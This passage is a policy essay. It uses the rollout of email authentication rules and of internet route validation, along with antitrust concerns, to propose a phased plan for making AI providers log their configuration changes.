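In October 2023, Google announced that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing and stay below a spam limit (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Yahoo announced similar rules at the same time. Microsoft joined in May 2025 (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026, *From Matrix to Metrics*). No single company controls email, but a shop can't choose which mailbox service its customers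 use, so it needs every large one to accept its messages.

Google introduced the penalties slowly. It first returned temporary errors for a small portion of faulty messages, with a code identifying the fault. Mail systems normally retry after such errors, so senders got a warning before they lost much mail. Google planned to start gradual rejection in April 2024 and to enforce the DMARC requirement no earlier than June. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes stricter enforcement from November 2025, including permanent rejections. The threshold is also hard to dodge, because Google adds up the messages from all of a domain's subdomains and permanently classes a sender as a bulk sender once it reaches the limit.

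DMARC adoption rose quickly. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found that 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains had valid DMARC records in 2023 and 52.1% had them in early 2026. According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. EasyDMARC and Valimail both sell DMARC services, and adoption was already growing before the rules. But in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026), Berezin, who measures the most popular million domains daily, also sees a clear step up in adoption after the rules.

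Many senders did only what Google and Yahoo required, which was to publish a record with the policy "none". In July 2026, Berezin found that only 46.9% of the domains with a record fully enforced "quarantine" or "reject". The most common record, which 58,064 domains had published word for word, has no address for reports and the policy "none", which doesn't stop forged messages.

A 2017 US government directive set a higher standard, requiring civilian federal agencies to reach "reject". DMARC adoption among them rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). Agencies have to follow such orders, so this speed doesn't indicate what private companies would do. But the difference in requirements still suggests that if a gatekeeper for AI services checks only that a log entry exists, it should expect many entries that contain almost nothing.

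### How networks reject invalid routes

The internet consists of separate networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach. A network can, by mistake or on purpose, announce addresses that belong to someone else and divert their traffic. Under Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed authorisation naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the authorisation.

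Nobody can make every network take part, and *SoK* (2024), a review of RPKI research, describes a circular problem in which operators wait because too few others have joined. In 2019, authorisations covered about 12.6% of address blocks under IPv4, the older and still common addressing system. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reported that coverage had grown from about a third of IPv4 routes in 2022 to more than half in May 2024. It reached 60.3% in February 2026, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). China then raised its own coverage from 4% to 81% in a few months, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*.

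Fewer networks reject invalid routes. APNIC found rejection at 26.6% of its measurement points, and explains that operators worry about dropping legitimate traffic. Yet Kentik found that invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the internet. This is mostly due to the largest backbone networks, which carry traffic between many others. By April 2024 all but one of them had begun to reject invalid routes, and Madory estimated that rejection reduced a route's spread by half to two thirds.

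Partial adoption was therefore useful because the right networks took part. Aggregators have similar influence over competing hosts of open-weight models, but not over frontier providers.

Refusal is also easier when there is an alternative. Between April and July 2026, *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced traffic from 1,811 networks towards addresses with invalid announcements. Fewer than 10% of the traces led only towards the invalid source where another route existed, compared with about a quarter where none did. Tian and colleagues suggest that some operators keep invalid routes to preserve connections. A company might similarly keep using an unlogged model that it can't replace.

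RPKI is less strict than certificate logging in one respect. Networks normally reject a route that contradicts an authorisation but accept one that has no authorisation. Address holders still have a reason to publish authorisations, because doing so protects their traffic from being diverted. A log gives an AI provider no such protection. If gatekeepers refused only services that contradicted their own log entries, a provider could avoid every refusal by not keeping a log. Such a rule could therefore only be temporary.

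Widespread rejection also gives attackers a new target. In January 2024 an intruder used the leaked password "ripeadmin" to enter the account where the telecoms company Orange España managed its route authorisations, and changed them so that many of the company's genuine routes became invalid. One route's reach fell below 20%. Someone who broke into an AI provider's logging account might likewise cause gatekeepers to refuse a genuine service, so the account needs strong protection and gatekeepers need a fast way to restore a service after an attack.

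Legal terms can weaken a system too. The North American address registry requires anyone who checks its authorisations to sign a long agreement, and some operators won't. Madory thinks this is probably why slightly fewer networks reject routes that contradict that registry's authorisations. Anyone should be able to check a configuration log without signing a contract.

### The competition-law question

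Competitors can break competition law by agreeing on how to treat a supplier. In April 2026 the FTC, a US competition and consumer regulator, and eight states accused three large advertising agencies of illegally agreeing on common "brand safety" standards. Websites that fell below these standards risked losing advertising. The FTC argued that the agencies should have competed to offer clients different standards. The agencies accepted orders that bar such agreements, and a court approved the orders. Because the cases ended in settlements, no court decided whether agreeing on the standards had been illegal.

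A private lawsuit can evidently end this kind of cooperation even when the court rejects the suit. X, the social media company, accused the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members of an illegal boycott. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because X had not shown harm of the kind competition law covers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). But the federation had closed its joint brand-safety initiative days after X sued in 2024, and in July 2026 it promised not to revive the initiative, as Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026) reports.

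A logging rule should attract less hostility because it concerns disclosure rather than anyone's political views. But if thirty companies agree to stop buying from one provider, that looks more like a boycott than if each company adopts a published standard. Rival clouds and app stores face a greater risk, since some also compete with the AI providers they would refuse.

There is little official guidance on cooperation between competitors. US regulators withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). AI companies have since sought a broad exemption to slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging". A logging standard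 would be a far narrower request, but its supporters can't assume that officials will welcome it.

Gatekeepers can reduce the risk by having an independent body write the standard in public, deciding individually whether and when to refuse, and keeping prices out of their discussions. The calculation above depends on thirty buyers making the same demand, but they don't have to promise each other anything. They would still need legal advice before announcing the demand. A law that requires the refusal avoids most of the problem.

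### A phased plan for AI services

Chrome, Gmail and the backbone networks all began with limited penalties and extended them once most honest parties could comply. The plan below does the same. A trial would probably change some of its proposed thresholds.

| Step | Who acts | Ready to move on when | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree an entry format | A standards body, with providers, hosts, buyers and auditors | Three separately written checking programs agree on 200 test entries, half of them faulty | Trial entries reveal secrets or help attackers |
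| 2. Reward logged services | Buyers and aggregators | Two frontier providers log, as do hosts with half of the aggregators' open-weight traffic | No new provider joins within a year, or auditors find that rewarded logs are false |
| 3. Require logging after an incident | Regulators and large buyers | Every provider under the duty goes six months without an unexplained gap | Providers start hiding incidents to avoid the duty |
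| 4. Cover new configurations in high-stakes uses | Supervisors of banks and hospitals | 99.9% of requests in these uses carry a valid entry for three months | Customers lose an essential service that they can't replace |
| 5. Refuse unlogged configurations | Customers' software, under rules that a regulator sets | Each increase in refusals passes a month without serious harm | More than half of a month's refusals are mistakes |

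**Agreeing on a shared entry format** lets one log satisfy every buyer. To avoid the email problem, the format should make empty entries invalid. An entry might need the date, the part of the configuration that changed, a hash of the new file and a short description of the change's purpose. If trial entries reveal too much, the standards body can move the revealing fields to a version for auditors and repeat the trial.

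Aggregators could reward logged hosts by ranking them higher, and buyers could pay slightly more for a logged service. If customers who together spend $2 billion a year paid 0.5% extra, the provider in the first example would receive $10 million, half of its logging cost. That may not persuade a frontier provider, but a small host with low logging costs could profit. If nobody new joins within a year, buyers should increase the reward or reconsider the format before they make anything compulsory.

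**Gatekeepers could require logging after an incident**, as Google did with Symantec. For AI, the trigger could be an undisclosed configuration change that harmed users. This could punish providers for openly explaining their mistakes. To reduce that risk, the requirement could last one year for a provider that reports an incident within a week and three years for one that conceals it. Purchase contracts or a binding commitment to the EU's AI Office could impose this duty. If providers stop reporting incidents while outside testers keep finding them, the rule is encouraging concealment and needs to change.

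**The rule should cover new configurations in high-stakes uses.** Chrome exempted older certificates until they expired, but configurations have no expiry date, so the supervisor should end the exemption for existing ones after, say, a year. Each provider should also log a hash of whatever it is running on the first day, so that it can't later pass off a new prompt as an old one. If a hospital would lose a service it can't replace, the supervisor can extend that service's exemption while the rule still applies elsewhere.

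**Refusing unlogged configurations.** APNIC advises network operators to monitor first, then block some invalid routes, then block them all. A hospital's software could likewise spend three months recording what it would have refused. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 daily requests lack a valid entry. If the software refuses 1% of those at first, staff have about one refusal a day to investigate. The share can then rise to 10% and finally to 100%, except for urgent clinical tasks. If too many refusals turn out to be mistakes, the software returns to monitoring until someone has fixed the cause.

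The body in charge of each step should publish the results, including the reason for any retreat and the date of the next attempt. Otherwise, providers could treat a pause as the end of the plan.

### Signs of failure

A plan can miss one deadline and still succeed. Google postponed Chrome's general logging rule once and then enforced it. A second postponement is more worrying, and so is a postponement without a new date, like Apple's delay of its encryption rule for apps. It would also be a warning sign if no provider had submitted trial entries three months before the deadline.

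Exemptions can weaken a rule even if its text stays the same. If providers claim the exemption for urgent security fixes on 2% of changes in the first quarter and 30% a year later, they are probably using it for routine changes too. The regulator should publish the share of changes and traffic that each exemption covers, and give every exemption an end date.

Uninformative entries may be harder to spot because they make the statistics look good. A provider might describe every change as "general improvements", or log hundreds of spelling corrections around one important new instruction. Each quarter, auditors could judge whether each of twenty random entries would help explain a change in the service's answers. If five or more would not, the format needs to be stricter. The number of entries is a poor measure of progress. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* (2026) reports surges of up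 to millions of DMARC records, and in many cases most of them disappeared over the following quarters. The share of requests served under a valid, informative entry is a better measure.

A complete log can also go unread. In research that Länge and colleagues cite, only about 35% to 55% of domains with DMARC had turned on its reports. Signs that a configuration log is going unread would be that nobody outside the provider keeps a full copy, providers receive no questions about their entries, and obvious errors stay unreported for months. The log's operator could test this by adding a harmless false entry, agreed in advance with an auditor. If nobody reports it within 30 days, gatekeepers should pay for independent readers before they extend the refusals.
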